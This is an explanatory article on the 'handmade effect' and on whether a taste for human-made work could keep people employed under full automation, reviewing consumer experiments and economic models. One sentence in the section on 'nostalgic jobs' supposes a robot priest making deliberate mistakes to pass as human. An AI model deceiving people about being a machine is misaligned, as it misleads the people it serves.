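# The handmade effect, and whether a taste for human-made goods can keep people in work after automation

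## What is the handmade effect, and what did the experiments show?

The handmade effect is the finding from consumer research that people like a product more, and will often pay more for it, when they learn it was made by hand rather than by machine. The first systematic experiments date from 2015 and concern everyday goods such as mugs and soap. Much of the current interest in the effect comes from the question of whether people will still pay for human work if machines can make everything.

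That question supposes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task at least as well as people, judging by the result alone. But a buyer may also care about a thing's provenance, meaning who or what made it and how, and no improvement in machines can turn a factory mug into a potter's mug. Some economists argue that a widespread taste for human-made goods would keep people in work and hold up the labor share, the fraction of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

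Experiments can measure the taste for human-made goods, often as willingness to pay, which is the highest price a person would pay for something. A hypothetical measure only asks people to name that price. An incentivized measure makes them pay with real money, which matters because people can easily overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. The human-made premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay because a person made or provided a good or service.

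### The 2015 experiments

*The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) reports four studies on whether describing a product as handmade or machine-made changes how attractive people find it. According to *Hand as Offense, Craftsmanship Uniqueness* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, the 2015 definition counts a product as handmade if the seller presents it that way, however it was actually made. This definition is practical because shoppers cannot watch production and most modern goods are made partly by hand and partly by machine. It also means that the effect depends on how a product is labelled rather than on how it was made.

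Together, the four studies gave evidence of a positive effect. The American Marketing Association's press release, *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), describes one task in which participants imagined shopping for a gift for someone close to them. They saw a list of items described as machine-made, including ceramic mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery, and then pictures of handmade equivalents, some with the words "made with love" or heart-shaped graphics. Participants clearly favored the handmade items for a loved one, and many would pay up to 17 percent more for handmade items in general.

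The 17 percent figure is most safely read as a rough ceiling on what the researchers observed. It is the top of a range, not an average, and it applies to many participants but not all. The release doesn't link it to a particular product, and the paper's abstract gives the direction of the effect but no percentage.

Fuchs and colleagues attributed an important part of the effect to a belief that handmade products symbolically contain love. Schreier described the reasoning in *Made with Love*, a handWERK interview with Tina Zickler. Buyers, he said, imagine that a craftsman loves his trade, since otherwise he would hardly have devoted himself to it, and that this love passes into the work and, through his hand, into the object. They do not need to know the maker to imagine this. Schreier granted that this picture is romantic but saw some truth in it, because a person who carries out every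 step of a chosen trade plausibly puts more love into the result than an assembly-line worker who adds a single screw.

Besides love, buyers might associate a handmade label with more effort, better quality, a one-off piece, greater authenticity, or a maker's pride. Schreier reported that buyers do expect higher quality and a more elaborate process from handmade goods, and like that each piece looks a little different. The researchers therefore controlled for all five alternatives and still found support for the love explanation. Their wording allows that the other motives may also contribute.

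Under full automation, it matters which explanation is right. If buyers pay extra because they expect better quality, the premium should disappear once machines match that quality and buyers know it. Machines can also vary each piece slightly, which would weaken uniqueness as a reason to buy handmade goods. It is harder to see how a machine could satisfy a wish for an object that somebody cared about while making it. *The value of making producers* (2021), a later paper, offers some support for the idea that the maker matters to buyers. Personal information about a product's maker raised preference for the product and willingness to pay for it, even when the information had no bearing on the maker's competence.

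Love may make the taste for handmade goods sturdier, but it also limits where that taste applies. Fuchs and colleagues found that participants were keener to buy handmade than machine-made products as gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant recipients. Participants also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. Both results fit the proposed mechanism, because handwork should be worth most when love matters most to the buyer. They also place the effect in a small part of household spending, since most of what a household buys is neither a gift nor a message to anyone.

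### Where the effect fades or reverses

The maker's presence in an object can also make it less appealing. In *The negative handmade effect*, Song, He and Jiang (2023) started from the same belief that makers leave something of themselves in their work, and asked whether this weakens the buyer's psychological ownership. This is the feeling that a thing is "mine", which can be weak even when the buyer legally owns it. They predicted that people who feel a loss of control over their lives look to possessions to restore it, and so turn away from an object that still seems partly the craftsperson's.

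In the first of four experiments, 209 American adults recalled either a recent incident in which they had no control or a typical day, and then rated a coffee mug. In the second, 218 undergraduates in Hong Kong read an article arguing that people have very little control over their lives, or one about the habits of birds. They then bid up to HK$20 (about US$2.56) of their own money for a woolen coaster. Anyone who bid at least the secret reserve price of HK$4 paid their bid and received the coaster. In the third, 220 Americans rated a scarf. The table shows the averages, where "baseline" means participants whose sense of control the researchers did not try to change.

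| Product and measure | Baseline, handmade | Baseline, regular | Loss of control, handmade | Loss of control, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, rating from 1 to 9 | 6.15 | 5.21 | 4.31 | 5.23 |
| Coaster, bid in HK$ | 7.98 | 5.04 | 4.44 | 6.73 |
| Scarf, rating from 1 to 9 | 7.08 | 5.83 | 5.03 | 6.07 |

The coaster result is the strongest evidence because participants paid. In the baseline group, the average bid was 58 percent higher for the hand-knitted coaster; among those who had read about lack of control, it was 34 percent lower. The baseline gap is well above the 17 percent figure from 2015, but it comes to less than 40 US cents on a very cheap object, so the percentage may not hold for a table or a winter coat. Bidders who must pay what they bid also have a reason to stay below their true maximum, so the bids probably understate willingness to pay. However, the comparison group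 heard nothing about production, so some of the premium may reflect the added story about Chinese artisans rather than a preference for handmade over machine-made goods.

The scarf experiment helps explain the reversal. Participants answered questions about love adapted from the 2015 paper, such as whether the scarf seemed warm-hearted and full of passion. They perceived much more love in the hand-knitted scarf (5.92 against 3.47 on a nine-point scale) but felt less ownership of it (5.17 against 6.34). Perceived love raised their opinion of the scarf whether or not they had lost a sense of control. The weaker sense of ownership lowered it only among those who had, and in that group its effect outweighed that of perceived love.

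A fourth experiment, with 401 adults, tested the ownership explanation by giving buyers another way to make the product theirs. All participants first saw an advertisement about people losing control of their lives. They then preferred a mug made by a modern, automatic process to one made by Japanese craftsmen, by 6.16 to 4.94. When they could choose the mug's lettering, colors and packaging, the difference almost disappeared (7.28 against 7.20).

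Temperament seems to matter as well as mood. Degirmenci, Mathmann and Mortimer asked people to imagine buying a gift for a loved one and showed three groups the same photograph of a mug, according to a release from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025). One group was told the mug was handmade, another that it was machine-made, and the third nothing about how it was made. The third group allows researchers to separate a liking for handwork from a dislike of machines. The handmade label raised perceived love and willingness to pay, but only among people low in "locomotion", the drive to get things done quickly. People high in locomotion felt more love for the mug when it had no label.

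The same researchers analyzed the text of more than 9,000 marketing posts on Facebook and similarly found that people shared posts about handmade products less when locomotion was higher. These results show that hurry weakens the effect, but QUT doesn't report by how much.

Other limits are more practical. According to *Handmade brands and product variety perception* (2025), consumers tend to believe handmade brands offer a small range, and those who want a wide variety are less likely to choose one. Qin and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how handmade production affects products and brands. Some research they reviewed links it to dirty, chaotic workshops and doubts about quality.

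### Human against robotic labor

In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) asked people to choose between a person and a capable robot, a choice that a craft label on a mug does not directly present. They expected the preference for a person to be stronger in symbolic purchases, where buyers want to express something about themselves.

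In the first experiment, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed. The work would be done by a human (a tattooist or a doctor, respectively) or by a robot under that person's supervision. The researchers told the students that both options had produced identical results in the past, a situation that resembles full automation. On a scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers for a stronger preference for the human, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3.5, so people leaned towards the human even for removal, which involves little self-expression.

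Two further experiments, with 322 and 402 participants, used posters of a human skull. Participants imagined being a doctor who wanted a poster either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. In one version, a human or an algorithm designed the poster and a machine printed it, so neither version was made by hand. People still preferred the human design, and more strongly for decoration. The difference arose mainly because they disliked the algorithm's design as decoration, rating it 2.31 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for teaching. Ratings of the human design were almost the same for the two uses (4.39 and 4.30). The other version, with a drawing robot, gave a similar result, and the extra preference for human work in decoration was concentrated among people with a strong need to be unique.

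In the last experiment, 201 participants preferred human production for eyeglass frames (4.47 out of 6) but were close to indifferent about lenses (3.69). The desire for something unique explained part of this difference, and love did not. This is in slight tension with the 2015 finding that love still explained the handmade effect when uniqueness was tested as an alternative. Both findings can be true, because the eyeglasses analysis explains why people prefer human production more for frames than for lenses, not why they like handmade goods in the first place. Most people also buy glasses for themselves and not as a sign of affection.

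The desire for uniqueness is the less reassuring motive for the future of human work, though, because machines may learn to satisfy it. Granulo and colleagues asked whether people would accept robots more readily once AI creates unique product configurations, and suspected that the preference for human-made goods might reverse where precision matters most. Their participants also paid nothing, and the human-made frame was priced the same as the robot-made one, so the answers show which producer people favor at equal prices but not what they would give up to have a person do the work.

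The 2015 experiments also don't support conclusions about employment. Because the effect depends on the label, a seller may be able to charge the higher price without hiring any craftsmen. When Zickler pointed out that goods sold as "made with love" often come from factories, Schreier replied that there was no conclusive answer, and suggested that craftsmen compete on quality and show customers in detail how they work. The experiments compared handmade goods with factory goods and did not involve AI, which can take over design as well as production. Fuchs and colleagues measured the appeal of single products, not jobs, wages or costs across whole markets. A person who spends more on a handmade mug may spend less on other handmade things. Whether the higher price covers the extra hours of handwork, and whether the worker receives the money, depends on those market-wide costs and wages.

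## How could a taste for human work keep people employed when machines can do everything?

Standard economic models of full automation end with labor's share of income falling toward zero. A recent example, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), assumes that people and computers can each do any kind of work. It also assumes that replacing one unit of human labor takes a finite amount of computing power in every kind of work, however large that amount may be, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

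These assumptions limit pay. No employer will pay a worker more than the price of the computing power that would do the same job, so in the basic model wages level off while output keeps rising. Restrepo shows that total wages end up at least as high as before automation, provided that labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs, but their share of total income shrinks toward zero. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations per second, and the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all computing power.

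Restrepo considers the objection that some work needs a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist with the skill of the best human therapists, available at any hour and perfectly informed about the patient, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. If people do place some value on the human touch, he argues, enough extra computing power can make up for its absence. Therapy then needs more computing power, but still a finite amount, and the labor share still goes to zero.

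A taste for human work could change the result at that step. If buyers want a person to do the work, no amount of computing power can replace that person. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of sport, whose appeal rests on human struggle and achievement. They accept that output could still grow indefinitely, because machines would only need to do enough of the other work. Both sides therefore agree that the economy can grow without human workers, but they disagree about how much of their income people would then spend on one another's work.

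### Reasons to want a person

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs in which employers hire people simply because they are human, although machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Its examples are priests, judges and lawmakers.

Korinek and Juelfs thought that nostalgic jobs, in which customers prefer a person to a machine, could keep wages above subsistence, but only under three conditions. First, customers must be able to tell people from machines, which may be hard if a robot priest makes small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. Second, customers must keep preferring people even when machines have an equal or better record. Korinek and Juelfs suspected that insisting on a biased human judge might come to look brutish. Third, people must have enough income, from work or capital, to buy one another's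 services. Even if all three conditions hold, there could be too few nostalgic jobs to support wages across the economy.

The second condition depends on why people want a human to do the work. The reason can be partly aesthetic, as when someone admires a painting more because they know the painter struggled with it. Another reason is achievement. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, had wondered whether professional tournaments would survive a champion's defeat by a computer. They survived his loss to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. People still spend more in total on watching humans play chess than on watching programs, as Philip Trammell observes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), although the programs play far better.

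Empathy is a third reason, though it is easy to overstate. Accountants and shop assistants once seemed to offer a personal service, yet many of their customers moved to tax software and automated checkouts, presumably because they mainly wanted to file their tax returns and pay for their groceries. Empathy is a stronger reason when the service is the company of someone who can feel for the customer, as it may be for a dying patient. Even then, a patient who would choose a human doctor over an equally good machine might choose the machine if it were much more likely to save their life.

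Trammell calls goods that only a person can provide "human-intrinsic". A concert by human players is one example, because robots playing identical music would be putting on a different kind of event. The concept is narrower than a general preference for human service, and it is the strongest basis for the argument against Restrepo.

### The Baumol effect without a technical barrier

A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. Barbers' pay must roughly keep up with factory pay, or barbers would find other work, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. If people keep getting their hair cut despite the price, haircuts take up a growing share of spending.

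The economist Alex Imas builds on this effect in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the buyer values. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as artists and craftspeople. Imas considers the rising cost of such services, which economists usually call a disease, "a feature, not a bug", because the extra spending keeps people employed. He compares the shift with the decline of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, even though farms produce much more.

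In the past, services were hard to automate because machines couldn't perform them. Full automation would remove that barrier. Work in the relational sector would still be hard to automate because customers don't want a machine to do it, and better machines would not remove that obstacle.

Another difference from Baumol's case makes the argument more demanding. Barbers' pay rises today partly because factories and offices compete for the same workers. If machines did all the factory and office work, that competition would end, and customers would have to push up the price of human work themselves by bidding against one another for a limited number of human hours.

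### Why substitution decides the outcome

How high customers would bid for human work depends on how readily they accept machine-made goods instead. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio in which people buy two goods when their relative price changes by 1 percent. People keep buying roughly the same mix whatever the prices if the elasticity is low, but switch easily if it is high.

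Suppose human services account for 1 percent of spending, and machine output then grows 100-fold while the supply of human services stays the same. If the elasticity, σ, is constant, the ratio of spending on human services to spending on machine goods is proportional to (H/M)^(1 − 1/σ), where H and M are their respective quantities. The table shows the outcome for three elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in the relative price of human services | Human share of spending afterwards |
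|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000-fold | about 50 percent |
| 1 | 100-fold | 1 percent |
| 2 | 10-fold | about 0.1 percent |

Human services become much more expensive relative to machine goods in all three cases. Their share of spending grows only if their relative price rises by more than the 100-fold increase in machine output. With an elasticity of 2, an hour of human service costs ten times as much as before, measured in machine goods, but human work accounts for almost none of total spending. So evidence that human work is getting relatively more expensive would not be enough to show that the labor share won't fall.

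Estimates for broad parts of the economy favor the optimists. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2021), Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri studied how spending and employment move between agriculture, manufacturing and services. In a 2020 draft they described an elasticity of substitution below one as the empirically relevant case. That is plausible for such broad categories, since a cheap refrigerator can't replace medical care. But it doesn't give the elasticity between a human nurse and a robot nurse, or between a potter's mug and a factory mug. The pairs that matter under full automation are like these, and they are much closer substitutes.

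### How a weak taste can be enough

Trammell offers a simple model in which human work wins even though people don't care much about it. A person's well-being, u, depends on goods made by machines, K, and goods provided by human labor, L:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine goods can contribute up to 10 units of well-being, and human labor at most 1. People can live well without human services, and even the first small amount is never worth much to them. L stays at 1 as K increases, because the number of workers per person can't grow.

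In a competitive market, prices are proportional to marginal utility, the extra well-being from a little more of a good. Marginal utility is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human labor. Multiplying each by its quantity gives relative spending of 10Ke^−K on machine goods and, with L at 1, about 0.37 on labor. The labor share is spending on labor divided by the sum of the two.

| Machine goods (K) | Relative spending on machine goods | Relative spending on labor | Labor share |
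|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9 percent |
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12 percent |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99 percent |

Between the first row and the last, each extra machine good becomes worth less to people because they already have so many, while human work becomes no more enjoyable. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine good falls by a factor of about 150, so spending on machine goods collapses even though there are twice as many of them.

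Labor's share rises toward 100 percent under any formula in which the well-being people can get from machine goods has an upper limit, as long as human labor keeps its value. Labor's share grows if each doubling of machine goods cuts the value of one more by more than half, and shrinks if the cut is less than half. Trammell presents the model as the best case for human work but argues that it will probably fail in the long run, chiefly because advanced machines will keep inventing new things for people to want.

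He also explains why standard models tend to miss this possibility. They usually treat the economy as producing a single output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines. In these models, labor can keep a high share of income only if it remains necessary for making machines as well as consumer goods, which is hard to believe once robots can build robots. If the two kinds of production are separate, machines can multiply without human help while consumers still want human performers. Automating machine production even speeds up the process, because machine-made goods become abundant sooner.

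### What people buy as they get richer

Cheap machine goods also make people richer, and richer people buy a different mix of things. If spending on human services rises faster than income, which means they have an income elasticity above one, their share of spending can grow even when relative prices stay the same.

In Trammell's model, too, richer people spend a larger share of their budget on human services. Suppose there are 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of labor per person. Someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services. A person with the average budget spends about half of it on them, and for someone extremely rich the share approaches five-sixths. All three have the same tastes, but the poorest has more urgent things to buy.

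Comin and colleagues estimated how much of the shift between sectors came from rising incomes and how much from changing prices, using data from 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India. Imas relies on an estimate from their 2019 draft, which attributes over 75 percent of the shift in employment between sectors to income. The figure is over 73 percent in the 2020 draft, and the abstract of the published paper gives no number, only "the bulk". Comin explained the idea in Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021) by asking whether someone who earns more would rather buy a new refrigerator or help pay for a child's college education.

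The precise percentage depends on the model. Using a different formula for preferences, the economist Timo Boppart found that income and prices contributed about equally. A more serious problem for the argument is that services in the American household data include housing, utilities and television subscriptions, none of which involves much human contact. The fact that richer people buy more services therefore doesn't show that they want more human attention.

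Imas's figures on household spending are more relevant. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for categories such as eating out, entertainment and education. People often value the person providing these services, but until very recently nobody could buy a good machine alternative. A family that pays for a private tutor may want a human tutor or may just want the child to pass the exam, and spending data can't distinguish between these motives.

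Imas gives a psychological reason to expect demand for human work to keep growing. People want some things partly because others can't have them, and more wealth doesn't satisfy this desire because it rests on comparison. A person's time stays scarce even when machines can copy their own products endlessly. His evidence comes from his own experiments on exclusivity and AI-made art, not from the 2015 research on handmade goods. His experiments suggest that people are motivated by exclusivity, whereas the 2015 research suggests the motive is love.

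This matters for a problem Imas raised earlier. If automation destroys most wages, the owners of machines may have all they want while everyone else has no money to spend, and total demand could fall. A desire that is hard to satisfy would give the owners a reason to keep spending, and some of that spending would go to workers. Workers would still depend on the owners' tastes, or on some other way of spreading income.

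Imas's conclusion is more modest than Trammell's best case. Imas predicts that the relational sector will grow as a share of spending and employment in rich countries. He accepts that labor's share of all income may shrink, but he claims it will remain "substantial", and he points out that the more relational parts of the American economy already employ nearly 50 million people. He doesn't say how large a share would count as substantial, so his prediction might fit a labor share of 40 percent or one of 15 percent.

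### From a premium to a bottleneck

A human-made premium shows that people value human work. For the labor share to hold up, human work must also be a bottleneck. Restrepo defines work as a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. He calls all other work supplementary and suggests that this probably includes arts and crafts and hospitality, because people would miss them but the economy would keep growing without them.

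Suppose a factory mug costs $10 and buyers will pay 17 percent more for a handmade one, the top figure from the 2015 research. The potter can charge $11.70. If automation cuts the price of the factory mug to $1 and the premium stays at 17 percent, she can charge only $1.17. Buyers' preference for handmade mugs hasn't changed in percentage terms, but the extra amount they will pay has dropped from $1.70 to 17 cents.

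A fixed percentage premium fits Restrepo's model. Buyers treat one handmade mug as equal to 1.17 factory mugs, so a finite quantity of machine output can always replace the potter's work. In Trammell's model, by contrast, the value of human work relative to machine goods rises steeply as machine goods become abundant. The case for a high labor share therefore requires the percentage premium to grow as machine goods get cheaper. For example, if the price of a factory mug fell to $1 and the premium stayed at $1.70, the handmade mug would sell for $2.70, and the premium would have risen from 17 percent to 170 percent.

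The potter with the fixed 17 percent premium isn't necessarily worse off. At five mugs an hour, her hourly takings fall from $58.50 to $5.85, but she can still afford the same things if everything else she buys is also ten times cheaper. Her share of the economy's income falls by nine-tenths, though, if the economy produces ten times as much.

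## Do people still pay for human work when a machine does it as well?

Some of the strongest evidence that people still pay for human work comes from art. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI was said to have contributed to the picture and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent, but raised the value of AI-generated work by only 21 percent. Imas's explanation is that any AI involvement made a print feel reproducible, whatever the stated number of copies.

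These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not how much more bidders pay for human-made prints. If bidders valued both kinds of print equally when many copies existed, the only copy of a human-made print would be worth about 19 percent more than the only copy of an AI-generated one (1.44 divided by 1.21). If they already valued the human-made print more, the gap would be wider.

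The experiment builds on the idea that people want some things partly because others can't have them. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, first tested this by letting participants buy a custom T-shirt with money they earned in the session. When the experimenter publicly barred a few randomly chosen people from buying, the others were willing to pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy. The difference in averages was smaller, at $1.69. In a later online experiment with an art print, the median was $6 with exclusion and $4 without it.

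Another of their experiments, with 446 people, suggests that rivalry is the cause. Participants bid more for the print as the number of people who might miss out rose from one to three, but not if they knew those people wanted it less than they did.

Exclusivity doesn't require a human maker. Companies already restrict the supply of some factory goods, and Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition sneakers that sell at huge markups. A taste for exclusivity therefore helps human workers only if buyers doubt that machine-made things are really scarce. The print experiment suggests that they do, though limiting the copies of an AI picture still brought a 21 percent gain.

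Labels can also lead people to value human work above AI work when neither is exclusive. In one exercise from experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar, summarized by Columbia Business School, participants valued art labeled as AI-made 62 percent lower than art labeled as human-made. However, the human label raised a picture's value when it appeared beside AI-labeled art but not beside other human work, so the premium may partly be a reaction to the presence of AI art.

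The evidence from music is more mixed. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, report that listeners were on average keener to hear AI-generated songs again than human-made ones. Learning that AI had generated a song made them less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. In another of their experiments, which used only electronic dance music, the AI label didn't lower ratings.

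In all these cases people respond to what they believe about a work's origin, and they are often wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyzes an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures. The two most common favorites were both made by AI, yet people's favorites tended to be pictures they believed a human had made. Without trustworthy proof of origin, sellers of AI work can also charge the premium for human-made work.

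### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the premium with real payments. Their three preregistered studies involved 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 computer games. In Study 1, 296 people each designed games with an AI coding agent. They started from plain black-and-white games similar to Tetris or Pong and gave the agent three rounds of instructions, testing the game after each round.

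The AI also designed games on its own. A language model wrote one short idea for improving the plain game, and the same coding agent implemented it. The AI was at a disadvantage because it couldn't test or revise the result.

Participants then tried a game and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least another minute instead of the plain original. A spinner picked a random price, and anyone who had named more than that paid the random price and played the improved game. Under this rule people do best by answering honestly, because a higher answer could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a game they wanted. The human designer received a bonus equal to the amount the buyer had named.

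On average, people would pay $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones. In Study 2, 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators made games under the same conditions, and in Study 3 a new group of 549 buyers valued them. Buyers were still willing to pay 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. They also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative.

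Amateur designers had expected buyers to pay 9 cents less for the AI's game than for their own, and professionals had expected them to pay 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. The designers also valued the work for its own sake, with 71.5 percent of the amateurs' answers showing a willingness to pay for a personal link to the finished game. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI could displace the kind of work people would most like to keep.

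So far the experiment shows only that the machine was better at the job. To isolate a taste for human work, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a person or the AI had designed each game, and did not tell others. Such a taste would shrink the AI's advantage among the informed buyers. Across all the studies, the advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.79).

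The uninformed buyers had not worked out who designed each game. On average, they gave the AI's games a 59.3 percent chance of being human-designed and the human-designed games a 58.2 percent chance. Informed buyers noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled the designer for 92.8 percent of games. In Study 3, also telling some buyers that the human designer would receive the amount they named made no detectable difference.

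The experiment could still have missed a modest preference. The table shows how much disclosure reduced the AI's advantage, along with the largest reduction consistent with the data at 95 percent confidence, calculated from the paper's standard errors and p-values.

| Sample | AI's advantage, origin hidden | AI's advantage, origin disclosed | Reduction | Largest reduction not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
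| Study 1 | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents | about 13 cents |
| All studies combined | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents | about 7 cents |

The top premium in the 2015 research on handmade goods, 17 percent, would add about 6 cents to a 37-cent game. The experiment can't rule out a premium of that size, but it does rule out anything close to the 58 percent premium for the hand-knitted coaster, which would add about 21 cents. Buyers who knew the games' origin still valued the AI's games more, so any preference they had for human design was too weak to change the outcome.

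### Why the games and the art prints gave different answers

The "human" games in Study 1 were partly AI work. Buyers read on the label that another participant had designed the game with an AI, so they were choosing between a person directing an AI and an AI directing itself. If slight AI involvement is enough to spoil the appeal of a print, as Imas claims, it may have spoiled the appeal of these games too. In that case the two results are compatible, but the premium might go only to people who work without AI, which would be bad news for the many who now use it.

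This may not be the whole explanation. In a study by Granulo and colleagues, people who judged posters preferred a human design even when a machine had printed it, although they paid nothing.

The type of product probably matters too. Buyers played each game for about a minute, in private, and had nothing to keep, display or give away. The games weren't unique, and buying one expressed little about the buyer. Earlier research would predict a weak preference for human work under these conditions.

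Buyers in Study 1 had just designed games themselves, which should also have helped the human designers, since the buyers knew the effort involved and might have felt some solidarity. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work behind many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. They also acknowledge that buyers might care more about a maker they had come to know.

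A closer test would auction physical goods of equal appeal, with no AI in the human-made versions. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) sets out a plan for such a test, using art prints and mugs printed with haiku. The researchers first select human and AI works that people can't tell apart, and match the pictures on what people say they would pay without knowing the source. Bidders then compete in groups of four, each with £12 to spend, and see either only human-made items or only AI-made ones. If Horton, White and Iyengar are right that the human label helps only when the work is shown beside AI work, this design could produce a smaller premium for human work than a shop that sells both.

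### Lower ratings, similar payments

People reliably say they think less of AI writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it, and several attempts to remove the effect failed.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether such ratings carry over into payment. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. They interrupted the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text to read it.

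The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with large drops in authenticity and literary merit. But it reduced willingness to pay by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and willingness to work by 0.04 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for a human-written story. Among them, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still had almost no effect on what they offered.

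These results rule out a large effect on payment (above 0.18 standard deviations) but not a small one. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, a 0.28 standard deviation fall in ratings would cut the average offer by about 1.3 cents, or roughly 7 percent, which is probably too little for the experiment to detect. So the ratings and the payments may conflict less than they seem to.

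The timing of the question could also hide a preference for human writing, because people halfway through a story may pay to find out how it ends, whoever wrote it. The AI label might have put more of them off if they had seen it while choosing a book in a shop. Readers knew the supposed author from the start, so Abel and Johnson tried to address this by timing how long they read. Readers told that AI wrote the story spent only about 2 percent less time on it, but they had already agreed to take part in a paid study and had no other story to choose.

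### When an image marketplace admitted AI

Ordinary purchases provide a test without these artificial conditions. In December 2022 a large online image platform began to accept AI-generated pictures, which sellers had to label, but kept them out of some markets, chiefly those for editorial images. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used those markets as a comparison in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, with a sample of over 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers.

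Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, summarizes the results for Stanford's business school. Total sales rose by 39 percent after AI images arrived, while purchases of non-AI images fell. The number of artists working without AI dropped by 23 percent. Goldberg concluded that AI images appear to be substitutes for non-AI images. When the two are substitutes, cheaper machine goods reduce the share of spending on human work.

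The labels didn't stop buyers from switching, but these buyers had little reason to care about them. Many were bloggers or businesses that needed a picture for an article or a pamphlet, and their own readers might never learn where it came from. AI also gave buyers more choice, with 78 percent more new images a month than in the markets without AI. A buyer with a mild preference for human work might still take the AI picture because it fits the article better. The fall in the number of artists doesn't measure lost jobs, because some sellers adopted AI tools and stayed.

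### Waiters, musicians and baristas

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek points to jobs that survived long after machines could apparently do them. The restaurant chain Chili's had tablets for ordering and paying at the table in 125 branches in 2013, and thousands of restaurants now have them. Yet the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and official forecasters expect the number to fall by only 1 percent over a decade.

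Ozimek infers that diners value being served by a person. He notes that expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets and often employ more staff per table, which is consistent with people wanting more human service as their incomes rise. But a tablet replaces only part of a waiter's job. Customers have to enter their own orders, and someone still has to carry plates, clear tables and deal with wrong orders. American diners also pay much of a waiter's income in tips, so a restaurant saves less by cutting the job than the waiter earns. A better test would be a robot that did everything a good waiter does.

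Live music comes closer to testing this, because a recording can reproduce a better performance than most bars could book. The phonograph dates from 1877 and the player piano from 1895, yet over 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Ozimek observes that people will pay to hear a bad bar band when they could listen to Johnny Cash almost for free.

The total is less impressive after allowing for population growth. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per person. The total also includes people who write or record music, whose work the technology helped to sell. People at a bar also get company, dancing and atmosphere, so they may not be paying for human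 musicianship alone.

Musicians lost work where the music was only an accompaniment. After films with recorded sound arrived in 1927, the Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a campaign against "canned music", but it failed to save the jobs of musicians who played in cinemas. Ozimek accepts this example and adds that factories now make the vast majority of furniture, even though craft fairs survive. In both cases, lower cost or higher quality outweighed whatever value customers placed on human work.

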